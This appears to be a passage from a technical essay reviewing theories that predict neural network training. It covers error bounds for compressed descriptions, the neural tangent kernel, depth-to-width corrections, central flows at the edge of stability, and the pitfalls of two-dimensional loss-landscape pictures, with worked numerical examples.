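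Keeping enough information to recover the whole function takes far more numbers. Each neuron puts one kink in the graph of f, with position −b/w and change of slope aw/m. If the kinks are all in different places, no combination of changes to the other numbers can reproduce a change in one of them. A smooth, exact description of the whole function must therefore keep at least 2m quantities, or two-thirds of the 3m parameters. For the network of 240 neurons, that means at least 480 numbers instead of 15. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that the other third can be left out, because each neuron has a conserved quantity like λ whose starting value, together with two changing numbers, is enough to recover all three weights.

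Safety researchers mostly care about inputs that were not in the training data. For this family of networks, an exact description of the whole function cannot be compressed much. An approximate description could be much smaller, but the 15-average result does not show how accurate it would be.

### How errors grow with the prediction horizon

Wang and colleagues give a bound on the error of an approximate description:

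error ≤ e^(LT) (δ + Tε)

Here δ is the error in the starting values, ε is the largest error in the law, and T is the time span of the prediction. L limits how quickly two nearby states can move apart under the law. The exponential appears because an early error can grow at every later moment.

Suppose L = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, with the kept quantities of roughly size 1.

| Horizon T | Growth factor e^(LT) | Bound on the error |
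|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 44 |
| 20 | 485 million | 1.5 million |

The bound becomes useless a little after T = 6, when it exceeds the size of the quantities themselves. If the law is exact, making the starting values ten times more accurate extends the usable horizon by only 2.3 units. In the ReLU network, getting averages ten times closer to their expected values takes a hundred times as many neurons. This problem did not arise in the experiment because it ended at T = 0.17, where the growth factor would be under 6 even with L = 10.

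Real errors can be much smaller than the bound, because L is the same whether the law pushes states apart or pulls them together. Under du/dt = −2(u − 2), every run converges to 2, and the gap between two runs shrinks by a factor of 22,000 by time 5. The bound, with L = 2, allows the gap to grow by that factor. So a rapidly growing bound is not evidence that a prediction will fail, but a long-range guarantee requires showing that the errors shrink.

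*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) bounds the error from using an infinitely wide network to predict the training of one with m neurons, for some networks with one hidden layer. Two of its main conditions are that neurons near a correct solution get pulled back if displaced, and that disturbing one neuron has little effect on the others on average. With some further technical conditions, the error grows only as a power of the training time, and falls as 1/√m if there is enough data. The paper applies the result to targets that depend on the input along a single direction, where training can take a time proportional to d² or longer for inputs of dimension d. At d = 100 that is on the order of 10,000 units, and a bound that grew exponentially over that time would be useless. The setting is narrow, with synthetic data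 and a target that the network can represent exactly.

### Freezing the kernel

For very wide networks there is an older shortcut, which is to assume that K never changes. In a network with many inputs, K becomes the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that gives the effect of a training step on one input on the output at another:

Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

The sum runs over all the parameters, so in the two-weight network, where the derivatives are w and a, Θ is w² + a². *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel stays constant throughout training as the width goes to infinity. *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI* (Halverson, 2025) explains this as "lazy" training. There are so many parameters that each one needs to change only slightly, and the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. The kernel is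 also an average over many independent neurons, so it no longer depends on the random draw of starting weights.

The two-weight network shows the effect of laziness, although its laziness comes from unequal weights rather than width. With starting weights of (10, 0.1), the output again starts at 1, and K rises only from 100.01 to 100.07 by the time the output reaches 2, so treating K as constant is an excellent approximation. With starting weights of (1, 1), K doubles from 2 to 4 over the same change in output. Freezing K at 2 predicts an output of 1.86 at time 1, when the true value is 1.96, and so overestimates the remaining error almost fourfold.

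With a frozen kernel and squared loss, the result of training has an exact formula that covers inputs outside the training data, unlike the 15 averages. For a single training example x₁ with target y₁, the final output at any other input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + [Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)] (y₁ − f₀(x₁))

where f₀ is the network before training. If the ratio of kernel values is 0.5, the output at x moves by half as much as the output at x₁. With more examples the ratio becomes a matrix calculation, whose cost grows as the cube of the number of examples. A million examples need a kernel matrix with a trillion entries, so the theory gets rid of the parameters without necessarily leaving a small description.

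The larger problem is that a network with a frozen kernel cannot learn features, the patterns in the input that the hidden neurons respond to, because the kernel would change if those neurons changed appreciably. Halverson points out that training in this limit only interpolates between examples according to a rule fixed in advance, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Even in the 240-neuron experiment of Wang and colleagues, the frozen-kernel prediction moved steadily away from the true outputs as the kernel changed.

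*Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) describes earlier work in which the kernels of finite networks changed early in training and little afterward. A kernel measured after that early phase might predict the rest of a run quite well. But by then the network has already formed many of its features, and a forecast of what it will learn would be most useful before they form.

Other infinite-width theories allow features to change. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews mean-field theories, which divide the output by the number of neurons instead of its square root, so that individual neurons have to move substantially. The distribution of neurons then obeys a closed equation. For deep networks, a related method follows one representative neuron and uses a memory term and a noise term to represent the effect of all the others, much as in the Mori–Zwanzig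 formalism. These theories describe the feature changes that the frozen kernel leaves out, but they are harder to solve because they follow whole distributions or functions of time.

### Depth divided by width

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, take the frozen kernel as a first approximation and calculate corrections to it. Training the same network from many random starts gives a distribution p(f) over trained functions f, which they expand in the width n:

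p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

The first term describes the infinitely wide network. The second adds the interactions between neurons, which bring some feature learning and a dependence on the learning algorithm. Roberts and Yaida stop at this term. They find that the size of the corrections depends on the ratio r of depth (the number of layers) to width, because each layer adds to the deviations that the previous layers passed on.

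- As r approaches 0, the frozen kernel is accurate and the network learns no features.
- When r is small but not zero, the first correction gives an accurate account of a network that does learn features.
- When r is much larger than 1, results vary so much from one random start to the next that no effective description exists.

This comes closer than anything else in this section to what physicists expect from an effective theory, because it has a small parameter, an estimate of the error and a known point of breakdown. An engineer can even calculate r before training starts, whereas Fermi could not calculate the mass of the W boson. In a discussion of the book under a post by the LessWrong user jylin04, Roberts and Yaida put the error from leaving out the later terms at order r². They put r at around 0.01, and at most 0.1, for many practical networks, including GPT-3. The error would then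 be roughly one part in 10,000 to one part in 100, times an unknown constant.

The theory has some independent support. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) had already shown that the kernel's random variation in deep ReLU networks grows exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) calculated first-order corrections to the kernel's statistics, which matched sampled networks with as few as about 20 neurons per layer. These results support the ingredients of the theory more than its predictions about trained networks. Roberts and Yaida chose not to include their own experimental checks in their book, most of which concerns plain fully connected networks instead of the transformers used for language models.

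The theory is also less compact than it could be, because the ratio controls only how many terms of the series are needed, and jylin04 notes that the number of effective features in the resulting formula grows with the number of weights. The formula also describes a distribution over random starts, while a developer is usually concerned with one large model.

One commenter under the post raised a more basic objection. As r shrinks, the theory becomes more accurate but the network learns fewer features, so the predictability may come from severely limiting what the network can learn. Roberts and Yaida replied that successful networks already have a small r, and that raising it makes training less reliable from one random start to the next. Their reply is fair for networks scaled the way the book assumes.

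Some networks instead use maximal update parametrisation, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rates so that features keep changing by a similar amount however wide the network is. This is useful to developers because settings tuned on a small model carry over to a large one. But Roberts and Yaida acknowledge that it puts the network in a regime of strong interactions between neurons, where many of the book's methods fail, including the solution for the end of training. A depth-to-width ratio of 0.01 therefore doesn't guarantee a small error unless the developer has also scaled the weights and learning rates in a way that the theory covers.

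## Predicting gradient descent by averaging out its oscillations

Wang and colleagues could derive closed equations partly because they studied gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small. Developers take much larger steps, and the network's weights soon start to oscillate, which cannot happen under gradient flow. Several recent theories average out the oscillations and predict the path that remains. They apply to ordinary networks, including image classifiers and small transformers, and researchers have compared their predictions with real training runs step by step.

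### How training reaches the edge of stability

Gradient descent on the quadratic loss ½Sx² is stable only while the sharpness S is below 2/η, because each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With a learning rate η of 0.3, the threshold is about 6.67. At S = 6 the multiplier is −0.8, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks toward zero. At S = 7 the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times its starting size. Since S never changes on a quadratic loss, x would keep growing.

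In a neural network, the sharpness usually rises during training, a tendency called progressive sharpening that theorists cannot yet fully explain. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues show what happens next by training a vision transformer, a network that classifies images, with a learning rate of 0.01. That learning rate puts the sharpness threshold at 200.

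1. The sharpness rose and reached 200 at around step 2,900.
2. The weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew.
3. The swings became large enough to push the loss up.
4. The sharpness suddenly fell below 200, although nobody had changed the learning rate.
5. The swings died down, the sharpness began to rise again, and the cycle repeated.

This regime, in which the sharpness hovers around 2/η, is called the edge of stability. The loss rises and falls from step to step but still decreases over the long run. Around step 3,600, the curvature along a second direction also reached 2/η, and from then on the weights oscillated along both directions.

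The sudden fall in sharpness is called self-stabilisation. A quadratic approximation cannot explain it because it treats the curvature as fixed. In 2023 Damian, Nichani and Lee explained it with the next term in the expansion of the loss, the third-order term, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. Let w̄ be the centre of the swing, u the sharpest direction and x the distance from the centre. The gradient is then approximately

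∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term xSu drives the swing and changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The term ½x²∇S is the same on both sides of the valley, so it accumulates. Gradient descent moves against this term, so in effect it also performs gradient descent on the sharpness S, with a step size of ½ηx². Doubling the swing quadruples this step size, which is why the sharpness falls so abruptly once the swings are large.

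### The central flow

The central flow of Cohen and colleagues is a smooth path that follows the centre of the swings:

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings, and one unit of time is one step of gradient descent. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, the theory sets σ² to the one value that stops it rising further:

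σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how quickly the sharpness would rise if the weights simply moved downhill. If moving downhill would lower the sharpness, σ² goes back to zero and the path leaves the edge.

Equivalently, the central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When the path reaches the boundary, it loses the part of its motion that would cross the boundary and moves along it. If several directions are at the threshold, a matrix Σ replaces σ² and gives the size of the oscillations in each direction and how they vary together.

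Under this definition, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 makes the network move twice as fast but also cuts the permitted sharpness from 200 to 100. The learning rate therefore affects which solution training reaches as well as how soon.

The flow also predicts the average loss during the swings, which is higher than the loss at their centre because the swings carry the weights up the sides of the valley. With one sharp direction, the difference is σ²/η, so swings with σ² = 0.0001 at a learning rate of 0.01 would add 0.01 to the average loss.

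Researchers had already observed that the sharpness stays near 2/η, and the central flow imposes this as a constraint, so matching the sharpness is weak evidence for the theory. The weights, the size of the oscillations and the loss are better tests, because the theory calculates them without fitting anything to the recorded run.

The central flow leaves out the details of the oscillations, which are the hardest part of training to follow. With k directions at the threshold, the detailed motion involves about k² interacting quantities and is often chaotic, but its average effect is predictable. This makes training easier to understand, but running the central flow takes more computation than running the optimiser itself, because a researcher has to keep recalculating the sharpest directions and how their curvature changes.

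### How closely it matches real training

Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and trained three sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) to sort. They used two losses, mean squared error and cross-entropy, the second of which is used for language models. They trained with gradient descent, with RMSProp, which adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient, and with a simpler version of RMSProp that has one step size for all parameters.

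They ran each optimiser and its central flow from the same starting weights. The two generally stayed close, much closer than the optimiser stayed to the ordinary flow, which lacks the sharpness term. The central flow also matched the smoothed loss curve, the size of the swings and, in general, the network's predictions. The match was somewhat worse for RMSProp than for gradient descent, and worse for cross-entropy than for mean squared error.

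Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, measured the accuracy of several such flows on three networks with between about 31,000 and 157,000 parameters. For gradient descent, every flow designed for the edge of stability tracked the centre of the swings more than ten times as closely as gradient flow did. In a longer run, the flows' error rose about tenfold when a second sharp direction reached the threshold, then about doubled when a third did. The flows were still more than ten times as accurate as gradient flow at that point, but the run does not show whether they would stay accurate for a network with dozens of sharp directions.

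Regis and Chewi also derived central flows for Adam and AdamW, the optimisers that developers commonly use for language models. These methods have momentum, meaning that each step partly continues the previous ones. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold as

(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ sets how much of the earlier motion carries over. At the common setting of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η, or 19 times that of plain gradient descent. It applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each parameter, so the ordinary sharpness can keep rising. In Regis and Chewi's tests with Adam, the flows came 20 to 30 times as close as the ordinary smooth approximation on two networks, but only about six times as close on the third.

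Cohen and colleagues found that the central flow is less accurate when there are large learning rates, sudden spikes, changes in curvature that the third-order term does not capture, or components with sharp corners, such as ReLU neurons. At very large learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges mid-training, but the central flow never does. A developer who relied on it would therefore get no warning of divergence, the most serious kind of training failure.

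### Three time scales

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow by informal averaging and left open the conditions under which it holds. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proposes a setting in which it should become exact. The loss is

f = g + εh

where g is a steep valley with a level floor, h is a gentle slope that moves the weights along the floor, and ε is a small number. If k counts the steps, the motion has three time scales:

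- k, on which the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other;
- √ε·k, on which the swings grow and shrink as self-stabilisation acts;
- ε·k, on which the centre of the swings drifts along the floor.

The central flow describes only the drift. Berthier's smallest example has two weights, x and y, with

g = ½(y + x)x²

h = −x − y

The valley floor is the line x = 0, the sharpness there is y, and the slope h pushes y upward. With a learning rate of 0.3 the threshold is y = 6.67, and one step changes y by

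0.3(ε − ½x²)

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the run starts near the floor at y = 5. While x is tiny, y rises by 0.003 per step and reaches 6.67 after about 556 steps. According to the central flow, y then stops. In the actual run, y rises a little further because the swings take time to grow. Once x exceeds about 0.14, ½x² is larger than ε and y begins to fall.

To describe this wobble, write the size of the swing as √ε·a and the sharpness as 6.67 + √ε·b. On the middle time scale, s = √ε·k, Berthier obtains

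da/ds = 0.3ab

db/ds = 0.3(1 − ½a²)

These equations resemble those for populations of predators and prey, and their solutions are closed loops. Each loop returns b to its starting value, so b's average rate of change over the loop is zero. The average of a² must therefore be 2, whatever the size of the loop. The central flow depends only on this average, so it predicts the drift correctly without modeling the rest of the cycle.

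How well the time scales separate depends on ε. For small loops, the equations give these durations:

| ε | Steps per swing, there and back | Steps per self-stabilisation cycle | Steps for the sharpness to drift by 1 below the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 148 | 333 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 468 | 3,333 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1,481 | 33,333 |

At ε = 0.01, a cycle lasts nearly half as long as the drift, so their timescales are barely separated. At ε = 0.0001, the drift lasts about 22 times as long as a cycle. The wobble shrinks in proportion to √ε, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the wobble only ten times smaller. Berthier's simulations approach the central flow as ε decreases from 0.01 to 0.00001.

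The x³ term in g makes the loops in this example shrink over many cycles. If its coefficient were small enough, the loops would instead grow until they were too large for the expansion to describe. In the neural networks that Berthier considers, the loops shrink while only one direction is at the threshold, for reasons that remain unknown. When a second direction reaches the threshold, the wobble gets larger and persists, because the equations then generally have no resting point.

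The derivation is formal, meaning that it matches terms with the same power of ε without proving that the remaining terms stay small or bounding the error. Berthier calls the results "conjectures with strong supporting evidence". They are weaker than Fenichel's theorem, which guarantees a true slow manifold near the approximate one. A real loss is also not already split into g and εh. A physicist can calculate E/M_W before using Fermi's theory, but a developer has no comparable way to determine ε for a new network and convert it into an expected error.

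### When the swings start too late

Berthier's derivation assumes that the weights stay in the part of the valley where the sharpness is at most 2/η. A small change to the example breaks this assumption. Berthier removed the term −x from h, which had kept nudging the weights off the valley floor, and set ε to 0.03. The weights then continued along the floor well past the stability threshold. When self-stabilisation eventually started, it was so violent that the run diverged, whereas the central flow predicts that the sharpness will stop at 6.67.

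A rough calculation shows why. Without the nudge, each step multiplies a small x by about 1 − 0.3y and raises y by 0.009. If a run starts at y = 5, x shrinks by a factor of more than 10²⁴ before y reaches the threshold. Beyond the threshold x grows, but it doesn't return to its original size until about y = 8.7, more than 200 steps later. By then it is growing by around 60% per step, so a few more steps can make a modest swing enormous.

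This is the delayed loss of stability seen in fast–slow systems, with x as the fast variable and y as the slow one. For 200 steps, the instability is detectable only from the sharpness.

Ordinary training is unlikely to fail in exactly this way. Berthier conjectures that the central flow is valid only if there is some disturbance across the valley, which could come from a slope, random noise or rounding errors. Training on small batches supplies plenty of noise. The example still exposes a gap in the theory, because the theory's validity depends on the tiny early swings it averages away.

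### Keeping the size of the swings

The central flow assumes that the swings immediately take whatever size will hold the sharpness at the threshold. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, gives them an equation of their own. Edge Flow tracks the centre of the swing, its direction and its size x. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, the direction turns toward the sharpest one, and the size obeys

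dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

where one step of gradient descent takes a time η. The swings need time to grow after S passes 2/η, so the sharpness overshoots, falls back below the threshold and settles after several cycles. The central flow discards this overshoot. Edge Flow also explains more, because the sharpness settles near 2/η as a result of the equations, without a constraint that forces it to. But if x starts at zero it stays at zero, so Marion has to impose a small minimum swing.

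Marion tested Edge Flow on three kinds of image network with between 293,000 and 661,000 parameters, using 1,000 images from four classes. It tracked the weights and the loss and reproduced the overshoot. In the one run that also included the central flow, the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, so the overshoot made little difference to where training went. Berthier compared several flows of this kind and reached a similar view. They produce cycles, but often of the wrong size or at the wrong time, so they are only slightly more accurate than the central flow.

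Regis and Chewi found a larger benefit in some cases. Their rod flow treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows how the rod moves, turns and changes length. For gradient descent, it was three to four times as accurate as the next-best flow on two of their networks. On the third, a vision transformer, all five flows were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow was slightly better than the others. In a run with two sharp directions, they also averaged the rod's swings over 250 steps, and the result nearly matched the swings that the central flow predicts. The mismatch fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06, where zero means identical. This is good evidence that the two theories describe the same motion at different levels of detail.

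Rod flow shows why a theory has to be tested across a change of regime. The original version worked when started well after training had reached the edge of stability. Marion found that when started earlier, it missed the edge and predicted that the sharpness would keep rising. In that version, the early growth of the oscillations depended mainly on the gradient at the centre, which hardly changes at the threshold. Regis and Chewi's new version corrects this and follows training through the transition.

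Edge Flow can still miss the events that a developer would most want to foresee. At a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent on one small network diverged within a few steps, but Edge Flow trained stably when Marion solved its equations with four small substeps for each real step. Finer substeps also removed the spikes in the loss at the start of the edge of stability. Marion sees this as a possible way to make training more stable, and it may be one. But it fails as a forecast of ordinary gradient descent, and solving the equations more accurately makes the forecast worse. Even with a single substep per real step, the method takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent.

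### Small batches and large models

These comparisons all used the whole dataset at every step. With small batches, each batch has its own gradient and curvature, so the swings no longer come only from the sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that gradient noise adds to the swings along the sharpest direction, which should strengthen the push toward lower sharpness. The paper proves that, in its setting, the real path stays close to a path confined to the stable region plus a predicted fluctuation. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives equations for the average and spread of the weights that include the central flow as a limiting case and add corrections for batch noise. Regis and Chewi list extending their flows to small batches as future work.

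Researchers have found parts of the same pattern in much larger models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports progressive sharpening in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model pretrained on four trillion tokens. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs. The models had 43 million to 787 million parameters and were trained with AdamW.

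Comparing the largest curvature with a fixed threshold does not work for small batches, because variation in curvature between batches moves the threshold. Cai and colleagues instead built a quadratic approximation of the loss at each checkpoint. They corrected it for directions that curve downward, which would make it blow up at any learning rate, and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at the real learning rate but blew up when they raised it by 20%. They found this closeness to the limit at many checkpoints, but with two main exceptions:

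- When the batch was small enough, the simulations after the early phase of training stayed stable at every learning rate they tried.
- When the learning rate fell far enough during a run, training left the edge and did not return to it. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, so a model may finish its training away from the edge.

Cai and colleagues also found runs in which the learning rate went well past the limit. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the limit was on average about a tenth of the learning rate. Training continued, although it ended with a higher loss. A theory in which training stays inside the stable region does not describe such a run.

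This is strong evidence that the edge of stability occurs in the pretraining of language models, but it does not test whether a central flow can predict a large model's training path. Cohen and colleagues expect central flows to work at larger scales, but say that checking would take too much computing power.

### From weights to behaviour

Researchers have mainly judged these flows on the loss, the sharpness, the oscillations and the weights. When they looked at outputs, they generally used data similar to the training data. Marion, for instance, tracked the outputs for one test image from the four classes the network had learned. Even on such data, a flow can match the loss well without matching the outputs. Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network at several learning rates, and at the higher ones the central flow and gradient descent gave visibly different outputs for a test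 image, although their loss curves still agreed.

One advantage of the central flow over the 15 averages of Wang and colleagues is that it keeps every weight, so it produces a complete network that a researcher could test on unfamiliar inputs. But running the flow requires the full training data and more computation than training does, and a developer who wants to know how a model will behave would learn more by training the model and testing it.

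## Two-dimensional pictures of the loss landscape

Unlike the central flow, which follows every weight in a network, pictures of the loss landscape keep only two coordinates so that people can see the loss as hills and valleys. Researchers have used them to explain why some networks are easy to train and why some do better on new data. But the pictures come with no equations for how the two coordinates change during training and no estimate of error. A point can also look like the bottom of a valley in the picture even though the full landscape still has a direction that lowers the loss.

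### How the pictures are made

For a network with a million parameters, the loss is a surface over a million-dimensional space. To draw part of it, a researcher picks a centre θ, usually the trained network, and two directions δ and η, each of which is a list of a million numbers. The researcher then calculates

f(α, β) = L(θ + αδ + βη)

on a grid of values of α and β. Every grid point is a complete network with slightly different weights, so a 51 × 51 grid means measuring the loss of 2,601 networks. The result is a flat slice through the landscape, which can be drawn as a contour map or a surface. The simplest way to choose δ and η is to draw all their numbers at random from a bell curve.

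A one-dimensional version is older. In 2014 Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe took a network's weights before and after training and measured the loss of mixtures of the two,

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_start + t θ_end

as t goes from 0 to 1. For networks that read handwritten digits, the loss fell steadily along this line. They concluded, as Vlaar and Frankle (2021) recount in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, that "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize". Other researchers drew the same kind of line between two trained networks, to compare how steeply the loss rises around each.

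In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted detailed two-dimensional slices and introduced a method for scaling them that many later papers cite. One pair of slices compares a 56-layer image classifier with and without skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The slice is a smooth bowl with the shortcuts and jagged without them. This fits their training results, since they could not train a 156-layer network without shortcuts.

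Papers on other subjects now routinely include such slices. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025), which is about animating people as they handle objects, uses one in an appendix to indicate whether the optimisation problem is simple near the solution. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines slices with numerical indices of the landscape to interpret how a control system learns.

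### Saddles that look like minima

The slope of the loss is zero at both minima and saddles. The loss rises in every direction from a minimum, but from a saddle it rises in some directions and falls in others. Random slices are a poor way to tell the two apart.

Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues κ₁, …, κ_N. Take a direction of length 1, with components u₁, …, u_N along the eigenvectors. The curvature along it is

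κ₁u₁² + κ₂u₂² + … + κ_N u_N²

The squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of all the curvatures. For a random direction, each weight averages 1/N, so the expected curvature is the plain mean of the eigenvalues.

Consider a network with 1,000 parameters, 990 curvatures of +1 and 10 of −20. The mean is (990 − 200)/1,000 = 0.79. The standard deviation from one random direction to another is

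√[2 (4.99 − 0.79²)/1,002] ≈ 0.09

where 4.99 is the mean of the squared curvatures. Zero is more than eight standard deviations below the mean, and the exact chance that a random direction curves downward is about one in two million. A slice through this saddle therefore looks like a minimum. Yet a step of length 0.1 along one of the ten downward directions lowers the loss by 0.1, whereas the same step in a typical random direction raises it by 0.004.

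Gradient descent is much better than random sampling at finding directions that lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the displacement along such a direction by 1.2, so a displacement of one millionth grows to 0.1 in about 63 steps. A random slice is therefore poor evidence about what further training would do to a model.

In *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions* (2022), Böttcher and Wheeler show that the expected curvature of a random slice is proportional to the mean curvature of the full landscape. On average, a saddle therefore looks like a minimum if the mean is positive, a maximum if it is negative, and flat if it is near zero. They tested this on artificial saddles with curvatures of +1 and −1, and returned to two of the cases in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

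| Upward curvatures | Downward curvatures | Random slices that look like a saddle |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | about 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | practically none |

The middle row is remarkable because 44% of the curvatures point downward and almost every slice still misses them.

They then examined two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9 for ResNet-56, which has about 856,000 parameters, and from −109.1 to 1,937.5 for DenseNet-121, which has about seven million. In random slices, both networks appeared to have reached a minimum.

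The remedy is to slice along the two eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues. A computer can find these by repeatedly calculating the product of the Hessian with a vector, without building the whole Hessian. In these slices, the loss around both networks appeared as a saddle. For DenseNet-121, moving a distance of about 0.2 along the downward direction cut the training loss by more than a factor of ten. But the loss on test images was large there, so the move would have made the classifier worse.

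In the example with 1,000 parameters, this remedy would still show only one of the ten downward directions and one of the 990 upward ones. The eigenvectors also describe the curvature only at the centre, and the curvature may change a short distance away. The choice of eigenvectors matters too, because a slice along two upward ones shows a bowl even at a saddle. *Landscaper* (2026), a software tool, can go beyond two dimensions with merge trees, which are diagrams of how separate valleys join as the loss level rises. The trees capture more minima and saddles, but someone still has to choose the directions.

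Li and colleagues had already warned that a convex-looking slice shows only that upward curvatures dominate. To look for hidden saddles, they mapped the size of the most negative eigenvalue relative to the largest one across their slices. This ratio was tiny in the smooth regions, less than 1% over a large area for a DenseNet. In Böttcher and Wheeler's networks, it is 0.3% for ResNet-56, where moving in the downward direction lowered the loss only slightly, and 6% for DenseNet-121, where it lowered the loss a lot. The ratio is therefore a useful check that a slice alone cannot provide. Jagged pictures are also more trustworthy than smooth ones, because downward curvature in a slice must exist in the full landscape.

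Random directions distort valleys as well as saddles. *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019) models the low-loss region as a set of wedges that extend a long way in many directions, and points out that random probing makes such a region look like a round well. If 900 of 1,000 directions are flat and the other 100 have a curvature of 1, nearly every random direction has a curvature between 0.07 and 0.13. Random slices would show the loss rising at about the same rate on all sides, and a viewer might not realize that the network could move in 900 dimensions without changing the loss.

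### The same function, sharp or flat

People often read a wide bowl as a sign that a network will do well on new data. The idea goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). The usual argument is that a network in a wide bowl tolerates small errors in its weights, so it cannot depend on fine details of the training examples. But rescaling the weights can change the bowl's width without changing what the network does.

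The network with two weights, output aw and loss ½(aw − 2)² shows the problem. At any minimum, aw = 2 and the sharpness is a² + w². Multiplying a by 10 and dividing w by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input but can change the sharpness greatly.

| Weights (a, w) | Sharpness | Loss after adding 0.1 to each weight | Loss after raising each weight by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
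| (10, 0.2) | 100 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| (100, 0.02) | 10,000 | 50 | 0.09 |

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks. Multiplying the input of a ReLU neuron by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, this rescaling can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks it can make many eigenvalues large at once, so counting the sharp directions does not solve the problem. Measuring the volume of the surrounding low-loss region would instead classify every minimum as flat, because in these networks that volume is always infinite.

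Sharpness still matters for training. At a learning rate of 0.3, where the sharpness threshold 2/η is 6.67, gradient descent can settle at (1, 2) but not at (10, 0.2). Predicting when the weights will oscillate requires the sharpness in the coordinates the optimiser uses. But a difference in sharpness produced by rescaling alone does not help predict how the network will answer an unfamiliar question.

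Li and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, the size of a network's weights can affect how sharp a solution looks. They trained a nine-layer image classifier with batches of 128 and 8,192 images, then plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp, as many people expected. When they added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the small-batch solution looked sharper instead. Yet the small-batch solution did better on test images both with and without weight decay. The apparent sharpness mostly reflected the size of the weights, which weight decay shrinks more in small-batch training because there are more updates.

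Their solution is called filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one neuron. After drawing a random direction, they rescale the part of it that belongs to each filter:

dᵢⱼ → (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) ‖θᵢⱼ‖

Here θᵢⱼ is filter j of layer i, dᵢⱼ is the matching part of the random direction, and the double bars mean length. A step of 0.1 then changes each filter by 10% of its own length. In the two-weight network each weight is its own filter, and one such step gives the same loss for all three copies (last column of the table). When Li and colleagues compared image classifiers using normalised directions, wider bowls went with lower test error. Rescaling by whole layers was less reliable, and in one case the flatter-looking network did worse.

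Filter normalisation removes the effect of rescaling whole layers. It also removes the effect of rescaling single filters in networks with batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's output and so makes the length of its filter irrelevant. But it does not do this for single neurons in a plain ReLU network. Suppose two hidden neurons feed one output, and every weight is 1. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the function unchanged, but the output neuron's filter changes from (1, 1) to (100, 1), and its length grows from 1.4 to 100. At α = 0.1, a normalised direction then typically moves the second neuron's outgoing weight by about 7 instead of about 0.1, so the network looks far sharper.

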